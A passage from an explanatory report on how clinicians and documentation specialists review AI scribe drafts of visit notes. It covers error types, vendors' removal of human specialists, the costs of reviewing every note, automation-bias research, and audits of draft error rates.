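# Human review of AI-generated clinical text and why it fails to scale

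## How a visit becomes a signed note, and why people were put in between

An AI scribe is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the visit note from the conversation. Similar software drafts discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. The usual rule is that a clinician reads, corrects and signs each draft before it enters the patient's medical record. Other clinicians use the record to treat the patient, insurers base payments on it, and lawyers request it when something has gone wrong.

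The signing review is the clinician's reading of the draft before signing it. Early AI scribes often had a specialist check first, in which a transcriptionist or documentation specialist who had not been at the visit corrected the draft, usually with the recording. Most current products have only the signing review, so the safety of the notes depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how much one busy reader catches. The draft error rate, e, is the share of drafts with at least one error of some stated severity, and the catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The residual error rate, the share of notes still wrong after one check, is then roughly e(1 − c). With made-up figures, a draft error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 80% leave 2% of notes wrong after signature.

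### From the exam room to the record

Guido Gallopyn, head of healthcare research at the speech-recognition company Nuance, described the job in four steps on a page published by Microsoft, Nuance's owner. The software has to capture good audio during a clinic's normal routine, transcribe several speakers accurately, turn the transcript into a properly formatted report, and upload that report to the electronic health record (EHR), where the doctor reviews it. A mistake at any step carries into the next.

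Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about a painful ankle, and her husband comes along. The doctor starts a scribe app and puts the phone on the desk. Some information is already lost at this point. DeepScribe (2023), which sells an AI scribe, lists people talking over each other, outside noise and long, meandering visits among the things that make the input hard. Emergency departments are worse, because conversations there have a lot of background noise and jump between several clinicians, as Manny Krakaris, chief executive of the documentation company Augmedix, told Fortune (2024).

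The audio doesn't include what the doctor sees or feels unless she says it aloud. If she presses on the ankle and finds the joint stable, she has to say so. In KLAS's *Nuance DAX 2021* (2021), a customer survey by a health-technology research firm, a hospital executive said that physicians now had to put more of what they were doing into words, which he meant as praise because patients liked it. Spoken details can also be missed at the end of a visit. According to Nuance's *Solution comparison* (2024), a sheet comparing the company's products, once a clinician using the standalone DAX Copilot scribe starts editing a note, the software cannot process any more recording for that visit. If the patient then mentions another symptom at the door, the clinician has to add it by hand.

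Speech recognition then turns the audio into words. The words that matter most are often short or unusual, such as a drug name, a dose, or a "no" in front of a symptom. The software also has to identify who is speaking. If a patient's husband mentions that he takes tablets for anxiety and the software attributes his words to her, the tablets are recorded as hers.

Next, a large language model turns the transcript into a note with the standard sections, such as history, examination, assessment and plan. A note is much shorter than a conversation, so the model has to drop most of what the three people said, reorder the rest and put lay speech into clinical terms. It can drop or keep the wrong thing, or turn a conditional instruction into an unconditional one. Because a language model produces text that is likely given its input, it can also add a sentence that would be normal in a plan for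 a sore ankle but that the doctor never said.

The last steps are review, signature and entry into the record, and products arrange them differently. In one version of Nuance's product, a specialist copied the finished note into the EHR by hand. In another, the clinician transfers the text by voice command or keyboard. In a third, the draft appears automatically in Epic, a widely used EHR system. Manual copying can introduce an error after the note has been checked, such as text in the wrong field. Automatic delivery prevents such copying errors, but it also removes a step in which a person handles the text.

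### Four kinds of error

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) provides the best set of real examples, from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians there used an AI scribe in July and August 2024, reviewed a sample of drafts from their own visits, and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm), as if nobody would correct it. The examples below all come from those drafts.

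| Error | Meaning | Example, with the physician's severity rating | What a reviewer needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something clinically relevant that someone said is missing from the draft | No mention of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed (5) | The recording, or a memory of the visit |
| Fabrication | Content with no basis in the visit or the record | A history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence (3) | The recording and the patient's earlier record, or knowledge of the patient |
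| Accidental inclusion | Something that someone really said but that does not belong in the note | The patient's ability to use a computer (1) | Clinical judgement |
| Misattribution | Something that someone really said, assigned to the wrong person | The spouse's anxiety medication, listed as the patient's (2) | The recording, or a memory of who was speaking |

Errors of the same kind varied widely in severity. One draft left out the patient's use of a supplement, which the physician rated 1, while the missing CT scan was rated 5. Fabrications ranged from advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given (0) to an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan (4). A count of errors without severities is therefore of little use to a hospital, and the ratings for each note reflect only one physician's judgement.

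Some mistakes fit none of the four rows. One draft reported the results of an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as those of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan). Another told the patient to have blood drawn in a week, when the doctor had wanted it a week before the next appointment. In both cases, someone had mentioned the information and it belonged in the note, but the draft got it wrong. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which tested two commercial scribes on scripted visits, put such errors in a category called "wrong output", separate from omissions, additions and irrelevant or misplaced text. A reader usually can't tell from the finished draft which step went wrong. The electrocardiogram could have turned into an echocardiogram in speech recognition or in drafting.

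Researchers also define the error categories differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. Taylor classes misattribution as accidental inclusion. To identify omissions, she asked whether the draft lacked anything the physician would have included when writing the note unaided, which covers findings that nobody said aloud. Under the table's narrower definition, an unspoken finding is a gap in the recording, which no improvement in the language model would fill.

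### What each reader has to work with

The recording is a great advantage to the specialist, who can replay a passage to check a doubtful dose or listen to the whole visit to find what the draft lacks. Nuance's *Dragon Ambient eXperience* (2023), a flyer for clinicians about to start using the product, describes the purpose of its quality review as accuracy and completeness. Completeness is the harder of the two to check, because nobody can judge it from the draft alone.

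But the specialist only knows what was audible. If the doctor said "left" while examining the right ankle, the specialist can confirm the word but not catch the error. The specialist also cannot tell whether the doctor changed her mind about the plan while walking to the next room or, without access to the earlier record, what the patient's condition was last spring. Augmedix sells one service that partly addresses this by having a specialist follow visits remotely as they happen and exchange messages with the clinician. That specialist works more like a remote human scribe than a reviewer of drafts.

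The clinician was in the room, knows the patient and made the decisions that the note is supposed to record, but she usually checks it from memory. Biro and colleagues point out that this makes omissions the hardest errors for her to find. She has to recall missing information with nothing on the page to prompt her, which is harder than recognising a wrong statement as she reads. She may also have seen several more patients before she reviews the note. In the Davis pilot, the median gap between the end of the recording and the physician's quality rating was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was longer than 21 hours. Those ratings were for a survey, so they do not show when the physicians signed, but they suggest how long after a visit a "same-day" review might happen.

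Vendors give clinicians some help with checking drafts. Nuance's comparison sheet lists a transcript as a feature of DAX Copilot, but not of the version built into Epic. In Microsoft's later product for nurses, a nurse can select a value that the software filled in and see the source passage from the conversation in a sidebar, according to Microsoft's *Review your AI output (nursing)*. Once the nurse files the entry, the passage disappears and only the transcript remains.

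Linking a note's text to its source works well against fabrication and misattribution, since a made-up value should have no passage behind it. It helps much less with omissions, because the note contains no value to select. To find an omission, the reader would have to go through the transcript from the start, which takes time the scribe was meant to save. A specialist with a recording and a clinician with a memory of the visit are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and omissions are the errors most likely to be missed when the specialist is removed.

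### Why early products needed the specialist

Doctors had other people type their notes long before AI scribes existed. In dictation, the clinician speaks the note into a recorder, a transcriptionist types it, and the clinician reads and signs it. Augmedix told investors that about half of US doctors have historically dictated their notes, according to Insider Monkey's *Augmedix, Inc. (NASDAQ:AUGX) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Once speech recognition was good enough, software wrote the first draft and the transcriptionist corrected it against the audio. Hospitals were therefore already used to having a specialist correct a draft before the clinician signed it, and researchers have counted the errors in dictated notes at each stage.

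*AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 editorial by Leung, Coristine and Benis, places this history in a three-stage scheme by the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera and his colleagues. In the first stage, people write the notes themselves with tools such as dictation and templates. In the second, software turns conversations into summaries with a person's help. In the third, software documents visits by itself and asks for human input only in exceptional cases. According to the editorial, health care moved firmly from the first stage to the second in the three years before it was published. Nobody reads every note in the third stage, so the question of how much reading is enough was there from the start.

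The move from dictation to recorded conversation made the software's task much harder. A dictating doctor is a single speaker who uses clinical language and roughly follows the order of the finished note. Conversation lacks all three features, which gave the software more chances to mishear. The software also had to compose a structured document from the talk, which it did badly before large language models. *Carte Blanche and the AI Black Box*, an undated post on DeepScribe's blog, says that the company's AI at first wrote less than 20% of a note. If that figure is right, the certified medical scribes behind the product were writing most of the text, not just reviewing it.

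Vendors used software to cut costs. While DeepScribe was raising $5.3 million, its founder told VentureBeat that human scribes cost too much for many practices and that AI scribes were not accurate enough to rely on. Vendors could sell something between the two by having a person correct the software's draft out of the clinician's sight.

Mistakes in a note were more serious because it was part of the record. A wrong medication in a note can reach the next prescriber, and the note also supports the bill. DeepScribe argued in the same post that the clinician bears most of the responsibility for a missed error and the vendor hardly any, whatever the signature may mean in a particular court. A company that wanted to sell to cautious hospitals had a commercial reason to offer them a second reader.

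The specialists' corrections could also serve as training data, because each one paired a bad draft with a good one. DeepScribe says its scribes' reviews trained its models on clean data, and Nuance's flyer describes quality review as part of an "AI learning loop". As the drafts improved, there was less reason to pay someone to correct each one.

### DAX with and without the specialist

The clearest case is Nuance's Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), launched in 2020, which the company promoted as documentation that writes itself. KLAS interviewed 13 people at 10 customer organisations for its December 2021 report, and they described DAX as "not yet fully automated", with human reviewers at Nuance going over the AI's notes in the background. One chief medical officer said that a note came back within a few hours. Another customer said the recording goes through the vendor's algorithm and then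 to a person "who scrubs the text", and added that Nuance was trying to make the process work without that person.

Thirteen interviews are a small sample, and KLAS does not claim that its samples are random, but they are enough to show that people worked behind the product. Nuance did not hide this. An article it paid for on the *Boston Globe*'s website says that a trained specialist validates each note before the clinician sees it. KLAS listed the human reviewers under "opportunities", as something for the vendor to improve on, alongside slow implementation and loose integration with the EHR. Customers were highly satisfied on the whole, but the service they were rating included a person reading the notes.

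Nuance later called this version DAX Full-service. According to its comparison sheet, a Quality Documentation Specialist reviews and edits the AI's draft, then transfers the note to the EHR, where the clinician signs it. The sheet lists a turnaround of four hours or more, depending on the contract, but Diana Nole, who ran Nuance's healthcare business, had told Fierce Healthcare in March 2023 that notes arrived within four hours. Either way, the clinician saw the text long after the patient had left.

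On 20 March 2023 Nuance (2023) announced DAX Express, a "fully automated" application that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, to produce a draft in seconds. Healthcare Dive reported that it was this fast because Nuance had removed the human reviewer, and said this raised questions about quality given the technology's known limits. Fewer than 100 doctors were trying the product at the time, according to the outlet. Nuance soon renamed the product, which appears in a Microsoft product sheet as "DAX Copilot, formerly DAX Express". Atrium Health's *AI Solution Improved Documentation Experience for Almost 85% of Physicians* (2023) describes the health system as the first in the United States to deploy it.

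"Fully automated" meant that no specialist checked the draft before the clinician reviewed and signed it, so the clinician was the first person to read it. In the announcement carried by Imaging Technology News (2023), the draft notes were "for immediate clinical review and completion", and Nuance's executives told Fierce Healthcare that the clinician always has the final sign-off. Nuance's comparison sheet marks "quality review" as yes for Full-service and no for both versions of DAX Copilot, although it also shows the user editing the note. The sheet therefore does not count the clinician's own reading as quality review.

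The notes did not necessarily get worse. In the notation from the beginning, Full-service left e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) of the notes wrong, where c₁ is the specialist's catch rate and c₂ is the clinician's catch rate for errors the specialist missed. DAX Express left e(1 − c₂) wrong, which would be equal or higher if nothing else had changed. But Nuance changed the drafting model at the same time, which probably lowered e. Drafts also arrived sooner. A clinician remembers more of a visit two minutes afterwards than four hours later, so reading the draft promptly could raise c₂ for the omissions that the specialist used to find. But she may put the draft off until the evening and lose that benefit. Nuance's published material does not give e or either catch rate for either product.

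Nuance still presented the specialist as useful in some cases. Nole said that physicians might still want a human quality review for long and complicated visits, and the company kept Full-service on sale. The comparison sheet recommends Full-service to clinicians who have highly specific documentation needs and don't mind waiting, and DAX Copilot to those who want a note in seconds and accept a standard format.

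### Other vendors

DeepScribe made the same change, though more reluctantly, at least in print. In an undated post, the company said that the AI's share of a note had risen above 90% and that people still looked at the output, even if only to read it through. It firmly believed that human review was fundamental to responsible deployment however accurate the software became, but conceded that the practice reduced efficiency. According to a 2025 editor's note on another of its posts, the AI now generates the delivered notes entirely, and people take part only in offline evaluation and in improving the models. The company's stated safeguard is now to analyse defects, retrain, and release only updates that meet set thresholds. This moves the human check from the individual note to the model. A sound release process can lower the average error rate, but only the clinician is left to correct a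 particular note that lists a spouse's prescription as the patient's.

Augmedix was more open about money, perhaps because it was talking to investors. In 2023 almost all its revenue came from services that involved people. That September it announced Go, an app that drafts the note with no human help from the company and returns it within a minute or two. In Augmedix's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Earnings Conference Call* (2024), Krakaris described the basic version of Go as the company's cheapest and "most scalable" product, in a segment of the market priced below $600 a month. The finance chief expected it to have a gross margin above 60%. The company's overall gross margin in the fourth quarter of 2023 was 49.3%, and its costs included specialists in Bangladesh and India. As the number of visits rises, software costs grow far more slowly than specialists' hours.

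Even so, Augmedix brought the specialist back as an option. With Go Assist, which costs slightly more, a clinician can send a draft to a documentation specialist, who edits it before the clinician signs. Elion, a directory of health-care software, lists the turnaround as one hour. When an analyst on the call asked why the company had added the option, Krakaris answered that some clinicians were short of time and some visits were too complex for the technology. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but a clinician's lack of time also affects the review before signing, the one check that all of these products still rely on.

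## Theory: what checking every note costs and why attention fails

Having a specialist review every note would have taken many people. Having the clinician read the notes costs the vendor nothing, but psychologists have good reason to expect that reading to get worse as the drafts get better.

### What a second reader adds

The formulas for the residual error rate, e(1 − c) after one check and e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) after two, are approximations, because e is a share of notes while c is a share of errors. A note is only right once the reviewer has found every error in it. If a draft has k errors and the reviewer catches each one independently with probability c, the note stays wrong with probability 1 − c^k. At a catch rate of 80%, a draft with one error has a 20% chance of staying wrong, and a draft with three errors has a 49% chance. Both approximations therefore understate the residual error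 rate for long, messy visits, where errors probably cluster, and they leave out any mistakes that the reviewer adds while editing.

A bigger problem with the two-check formula is that it assumes the checkers are independent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the textbook case, in which one inspector finds 70% of defects, a second with the same skill who works completely independently raises the total to 91%, and a third raises it to 97.3%. Cymek adds that people who check the same thing are rarely independent in practice.

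The formula uses the clinician's catch rate on the errors that the specialist missed. Measuring that rate requires running both checks. Using her catch rate on ordinary drafts instead avoids this, but it can make the result too high or too low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each, that half of these errors are false statements and half are omissions, and that each reader catches 70% of errors overall.

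| Case (made-up figures) | Specialist catches | Clinician catches | Notes still wrong, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both kinds of error | 70% of each | 70% of each | 9 |
| Both weak on omissions | 95% of false statements, 45% of omissions | 95% of false statements, 45% of omissions | 15 |
| Opposite weaknesses | 45% of false statements, 95% of omissions | 95% of false statements, 45% of omissions | 3 |

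The usual calculation gives 9 in every row. When both readers are weak on omissions, the clinician catches only about half of the errors that reach her, because the specialist has already removed the easy ones. When they have opposite weaknesses, the pair does three times better than the usual calculation predicts, so what the second reader knows matters at least as much as how careful she is. A specialist with the recording and a clinician who remembers the visit are probably closer to having opposite weaknesses than two people who only read the draft.

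Readers also change how they work once they know about each other. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In a laboratory study that Cymek describes, people checked a document for errors. The second reader spent less time and missed more when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another study, on verifying automated decisions in a chemical plant, loafing was so strong that pairs cross-checked no more than one person did alone.

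Cymek then ran two experiments on a search task that imitated mammogram reading. In each, about 20 people searched alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspector's marks. When they could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

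DAX Full-service resembled the experiment with visible marks, since clinicians knew a specialist had already corrected the note and had good reason to skim it. Some clinicians may have read more carefully once the specialist was gone, in which case errors rose by less than the formula predicts. But if clinicians behave like Cymek's pairs, the extra care would not fully make up for losing the specialist's review.

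### People and hours

The time needed to check every note is the number of notes times the minutes spent on each. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites an evaluation by Tierney and colleagues in which AI scribes documented more than 2.5 million visits in a single year at one integrated health system. If a specialist spent two minutes on each note, the reading would take about 83,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 46 people at 1,800 hours a year each.

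A health system of that size could probably find 46 people. But two minutes is only enough time to read the draft and replay one or two doubtful passages. To find omissions reliably, the specialist may have to go through the whole visit. If each recording lasts 15 minutes, the total rises to 625,000 hours, or about 347 people.

Shortcuts would help only a little. Playing the recordings at one and a half times normal speed would reduce the number of people needed to about 231. Reading transcripts instead would reduce it to about 208, since fifteen minutes of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 2,250 words, which takes nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But readers couldn't spot words that the speech recognition had misheard unless the result made no sense.

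The costs look no better for a single practice. A clinician with 400 visits a month produces 100 hours of 15-minute recordings. At $600 a month, the top price in the market segment for Augmedix's basic app, a vendor could pay someone at most $6 an hour to listen to them all, before covering software or making a profit. Reading each note for two minutes would take about 13 hours a month, which raises that limit to about $45 an hour. A vendor could therefore barely afford the quick check, which is likely to miss omissions, and could not afford the thorough one. This may be why Augmedix brought its specialists back only as an option.

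### Waiting for a reviewer

These headcounts would keep every reviewer busy every minute of the working year, which would make the notes very late. The simplest model of a queue shows why. In this model, notes arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and one reviewer takes them in order and can clear μ an hour on average. The times between arrivals and the review times both follow exponential distributions. The average time from a note's arrival to its completion is then 1/(μ − λ) hours.

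A reviewer who needs ten minutes a note clears six an hour. When five notes arrive each hour, the average note takes one hour, of which ten minutes is reading and fifty is waiting. If arrivals rise by just 14%, to 5.7 an hour, the average rises to 3.3 hours. At 5.9 it is ten hours, and at six the backlog grows without limit. The delay comes from uneven arrivals. Notes pile up during busy periods, and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to get ahead because the next notes don't exist yet.

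Notes wait much less with a large pool of reviewers than with one person, because each note goes to whoever is free, so the formula overstates the delay for a vendor with hundreds of specialists. But visits bunch together during clinic hours, which makes delays longer than a steady average rate would suggest. The vendor still has to pay for idle time or let notes wait. Keeping reviewers busy five-sixths of the time, as in the one-hour example, would raise the 46 reviewers to about 56 and the 347 to about 417. The four-hour turnaround of DAX Full-service is what one would expect if its specialists worked close to capacity, although a contract that simply promised four hours could also produce it.

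The clinician has a queue as well. She can't review one patient's note while examining the next patient, so unless her schedule has gaps, the drafts pile up until lunch or the evening. With 20 visits a day, reviewing the notes for two minutes each takes 40 minutes. Replaying every recording would take five hours, so she will nearly always do the quick review before signing. By the time she reads a draft, her memory of the visit has faded. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) consider this a particular problem after several similar consultations.

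### Why the signing review loses reliability

Every clinician who starts using a scribe also becomes a reviewer, so the signing review never runs short of staff. This is a large part of its appeal. Toro-Tobon (2026) reports in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. But this review only works if people who are already at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably catch the errors of a complex system, which Toro-Tobon considers a fragile assumption.

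Others had made the same complaint earlier. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a commentary in JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying too heavily on human oversight to make AI safe, and suggested design strategies to make clinicians' vigilance more effective. Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic argued in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, published in NEJM AI, that people have underestimated the mental demands of reviewing generated text, since humans follow the path of least effort and rely too much on automated aids, as Raka and colleagues summarise it. According to a post in OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, they also objected that accountability was shifting onto clinicians, and called for shared responsibility.

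These are arguments rather than measurements. Much of the evidence behind them comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and most of it predates AI scribes.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found it in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review also found that people became complacent, monitoring a machine less closely than they should, when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not cure this. A clinician checking a note between two patients faces similar competing demands.

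Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Researchers call the second mistake an omission error. The term refers to the person's lapse rather than to missing text in a draft, but a draft that leaves out a planned CT scan can easily cause such an error.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both mistakes in an experiment on software that warns prescribers about errors. Participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The software was still useful on the whole, because correct alerts greatly reduced errors. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, harder tasks and interruptions did not affect automation bias.

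That last result fits badly with the usual account. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and at the end of a shift. One experiment cannot overturn this account, but it gives hospitals reason to doubt that a quiet half hour for clinicians would fix the signing review. It would ease the time pressure but might not make clinicians trust the system any less.

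**Rare errors** are harder to find than common ones. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that if an AI model rarely errs, clinicians may become less watchful and miss the few errors it makes. AHRQ calls this a "vigilance decrement". Visual search researchers have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Cymek gives the example of breast screening, which has three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. Airports try to counter the effect by inserting fake threat images into the X-rays that baggage screeners see.

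If the same happens with notes, c depends on e and can't be set separately in the model. Suppose better software cuts the draft error rate from 10% to 2%, and readers, who now seldom find anything, go from catching 80% of errors to catching 50%. The draft error rate falls fivefold, but the residual error rate in signed notes only halves, from 2% to 1%. The signed notes can't end up worse than before in this example, because only 2% would be wrong even if nobody read the drafts. But reading now corrects 10 notes in every 1,000, down from 80, and takes the same number of minutes.

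Whether errors are rare depends on which errors are counted. Clinicians may change small things in most drafts but encounter a serious fabrication only twice a year. Making these frequent small corrections might keep them alert, or it might convince them that they have done their checking.

**Looking without seeing** is another problem because it leaves no trace. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

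People who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and people who worked alone found 4.2. The robot's good record lowered the catch rate from 84% to 66%. Yet both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers concluded that people in the robot group still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. A hospital that logs how long each draft stays open, or whether the clinician scrolls to the end, could miss this kind of lapse.

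Raka and colleagues argue that **reading a note involves shallower thinking than writing one**. A clinician who writes a note has to decide what matters and put it in order, but it is easy to accept a fluent, finished draft quickly. They cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. Preston and colleagues add that some clinicians do part of their diagnostic thinking while writing the note.

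It is plausible but not proven that this leads clinicians to miss errors. The generation effect concerns later memory, and a clinician who remembers a note poorly may still have caught a wrong dose in it. The argument is stronger for gaps in the reasoning. A clinician might notice that nobody had arranged a follow-up test only while writing up the plan, and a fluent draft can remove that chance to notice.

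**Omissions** are hard to catch for nearly all of these reasons. In the mammogram-like task, Cymek expected visible marks to encourage loafing because the second inspector can check the marked spots and give less attention to everything else. A draft note directs attention in a similar way, because a reader can confirm every sentence without asking what else the patient said. Small shifts in meaning are nearly as hard to see. Preston and colleagues give the example of a draft that turns a tentative discussion into a definite action. The words are all familiar to the clinician because the subject did come up.

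### The clinician who was there

Most of these experiments had people judge unfamiliar material on a screen. An obvious objection is that a clinician who was at the visit isn't passively monitoring for a rare signal. She already knows what the note should contain, so a false statement should stand out. She also reads in short bursts between other work, not in the long, unbroken watches usually associated with vigilance problems.

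Some cases support her. MDedge reports that an oncologist named Parikh noticed a recurring mistake within a week of starting to test a scribe. When a patient with prostate cancer had a slightly raised blood test result, within normal variation, the software recorded it as progression of the disease. Parikh reviews all his notes after each visit and caught the mistake easily. But the conditions were close to ideal. The error concerned the central question of his specialty and kept recurring, and he was testing a new tool that he had not yet learned to trust. The anecdote is weak evidence that a doctor would catch a one-off error in the tool's second year.

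A randomised experiment comes closer to testing the reply. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and zero in the next three. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. If an independent opinion protects people from a machine's errors, the second group should have done better.

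In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so a participant's accuracy was the share of its errors they caught. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, while the group that judged for themselves first scored 52%. The second group's unaided accuracy had stayed about the same throughout, so some of them had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in their own judgement still fell as the AI got worse. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

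This is evidence against the idea that having one's own view is enough, but it applies only partly to visit notes. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and nearly half had no professional experience. Heart sounds are also ambiguous. Someone who is unsure whether she heard a murmur has a sensible reason to defer to a system that is supposedly right 96% of the time. A doctor who has just told a patient to rest an ankle has no comparable reason to believe a draft in which she prescribed aspirin. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, which may have confused participants for reasons unrelated to trust.

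So the reply is probably right about some parts of the note and wrong about others. The clinician should be good at catching statements that contradict her own decisions, such as the diagnosis, the drug she chose and the plan, at least while the visit is fresh. She should be much worse at catching errors in details she heard but had no reason to dwell on, such as which of two relatives had the stroke or how long the cough had lasted. For these details, like the people with the heart sounds, she has only a faint impression to compare with a confidently worded draft. Being at the visit helps least when the draft leaves such details out. Experiments with planted errors can test this if they report catch rates by error type and use notes from visits the reader attended.

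Raka and colleagues observe that clinician review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer is competent at the task and actually does the review. Trainee doctors are the most likely to fall short on both, since they are still learning what a good note contains and have the most to gain from not writing one. According to the same paper, no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI notes.

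Researchers disagree about whether training would help. Raka and colleagues think medical schools can teach reviewing as a skill, using simulated visits, drafts with planted errors, and a comparison of how many errors students think they caught with how many they actually caught. Preston and colleagues read the research from other industries as showing that neither training nor accountability is a workable remedy for automation bias, which agrees with the 2010 review. According to the paper on the prescribing experiment, the interventions tested so far, including those meant to help people verify the software's advice, had also produced little success. The two sides may be talking about somewhat different things, because telling people to be careful has a poor record, but showing a student which four of ten errors she missed is closer to what airports do with their fake images. Nobody has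 yet tested the proposed course on AI notes, and even if it works, the effect would have to last through years of mostly correct drafts.

The alternative is to change the clinician's task. Preston and colleagues say that a hospital which relies on the signing review should treat it as safety-critical work, and decide when it happens, how long it may take and what the clinician can consult. They also question whether software should draft the whole note, when it could instead help the clinician recall and organise the visit while she writes the important judgements herself. Some people interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* wanted to go further and have the AI check the human's work for errors.

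A clinician who wrote the assessment and plan by hand would again do the thinking that goes with writing them, but would lose some of the time the scribe saves. But she is already most likely to notice mistakes in those sections. The software would still draft the history, which is full of the incidental details that she is most likely to read past without checking.

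## Audits of AI drafts against the recording

The draft error rates so far have been hypothetical. Researchers measure real rates by comparing unedited drafts with a recording or transcript of the visit. Their results range from errors in 1.47% of sentences to errors in 70% of notes. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and how strictly they judged it.

The main audits used acted or scripted visits, so researchers could put the same conversation through several products. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read 11 scripts, based on real outpatient visits, to two commercial scribes. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products, one of them free, on recordings of 14 simulated visits played in a quiet room. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*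 (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations under each of 18 set-ups. The most recent audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes.

| Audit | Drafts | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Notes with at least one error, however small | 70% |
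| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Key clinical facts that were missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | Note sentences containing a fabrication | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | Transcript sentences whose relevant content the note left out | 3.45% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Notes with at least one error that survived an attempt to refute it | 31.3% |

### Sentences, facts and whole notes

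The same drafts can have an error in 1.47% of sentences and in almost a third of notes. If a note has 30 sentences, and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, the chance that all 30 are clean is (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 64%. About 36% of such notes would therefore contain at least one fabrication. The notes that Asgari and colleagues audited were about this long, averaging 29 sentences. The two results still cover different errors, because the 1.47% leaves out omissions.

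Errors are unlikely to be independent. Of the 191 fabricated sentences in the GPT-4 audit, 54 came from a single set-up, which broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. When errors cluster, fewer notes contain any, but those that do contain more of them. Errors also clustered in the scripted visits, where Biro and colleagues counted 127 errors in 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 each. If the errors had fallen at random, only two or three drafts would have had none, but 13 had none. The other 31 averaged about four errors. At the 80% catch rate from the earlier example, 59% of drafts with four errors would still contain at least one error after one review.

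In the GPT-4 audit, two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of fabrications and 16.7% of omissions were major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the drafts contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major fabrications. Omissions are also the hardest errors to notice in a finished draft.

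These averages include set-ups that nobody would sell. One of the two best set-ups produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major fabrications and no major omissions. However, the team develops its own product. It also chose these results after trying many prompts on a small set of consultations, so the same prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new visits.

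Anderson and colleagues instead started from a list of facts that a good note on each visit should contain. The drafts averaged 16.4 missing or wrong facts per visit, and about three quarters of these errors were omissions. The free product missed or misstated 46.1% of the facts, while the rates for the four paid products ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%. Two clinicians judged that an average of three errors per visit could cause moderate to severe harm.

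Only one error was rated potentially fatal. A doctor treating a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had ordered immediate admission and a specific dose of an intravenous antibiotic. The free product's note said admission would be considered and antibiotics would follow if tests confirmed an infection. In another case, two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

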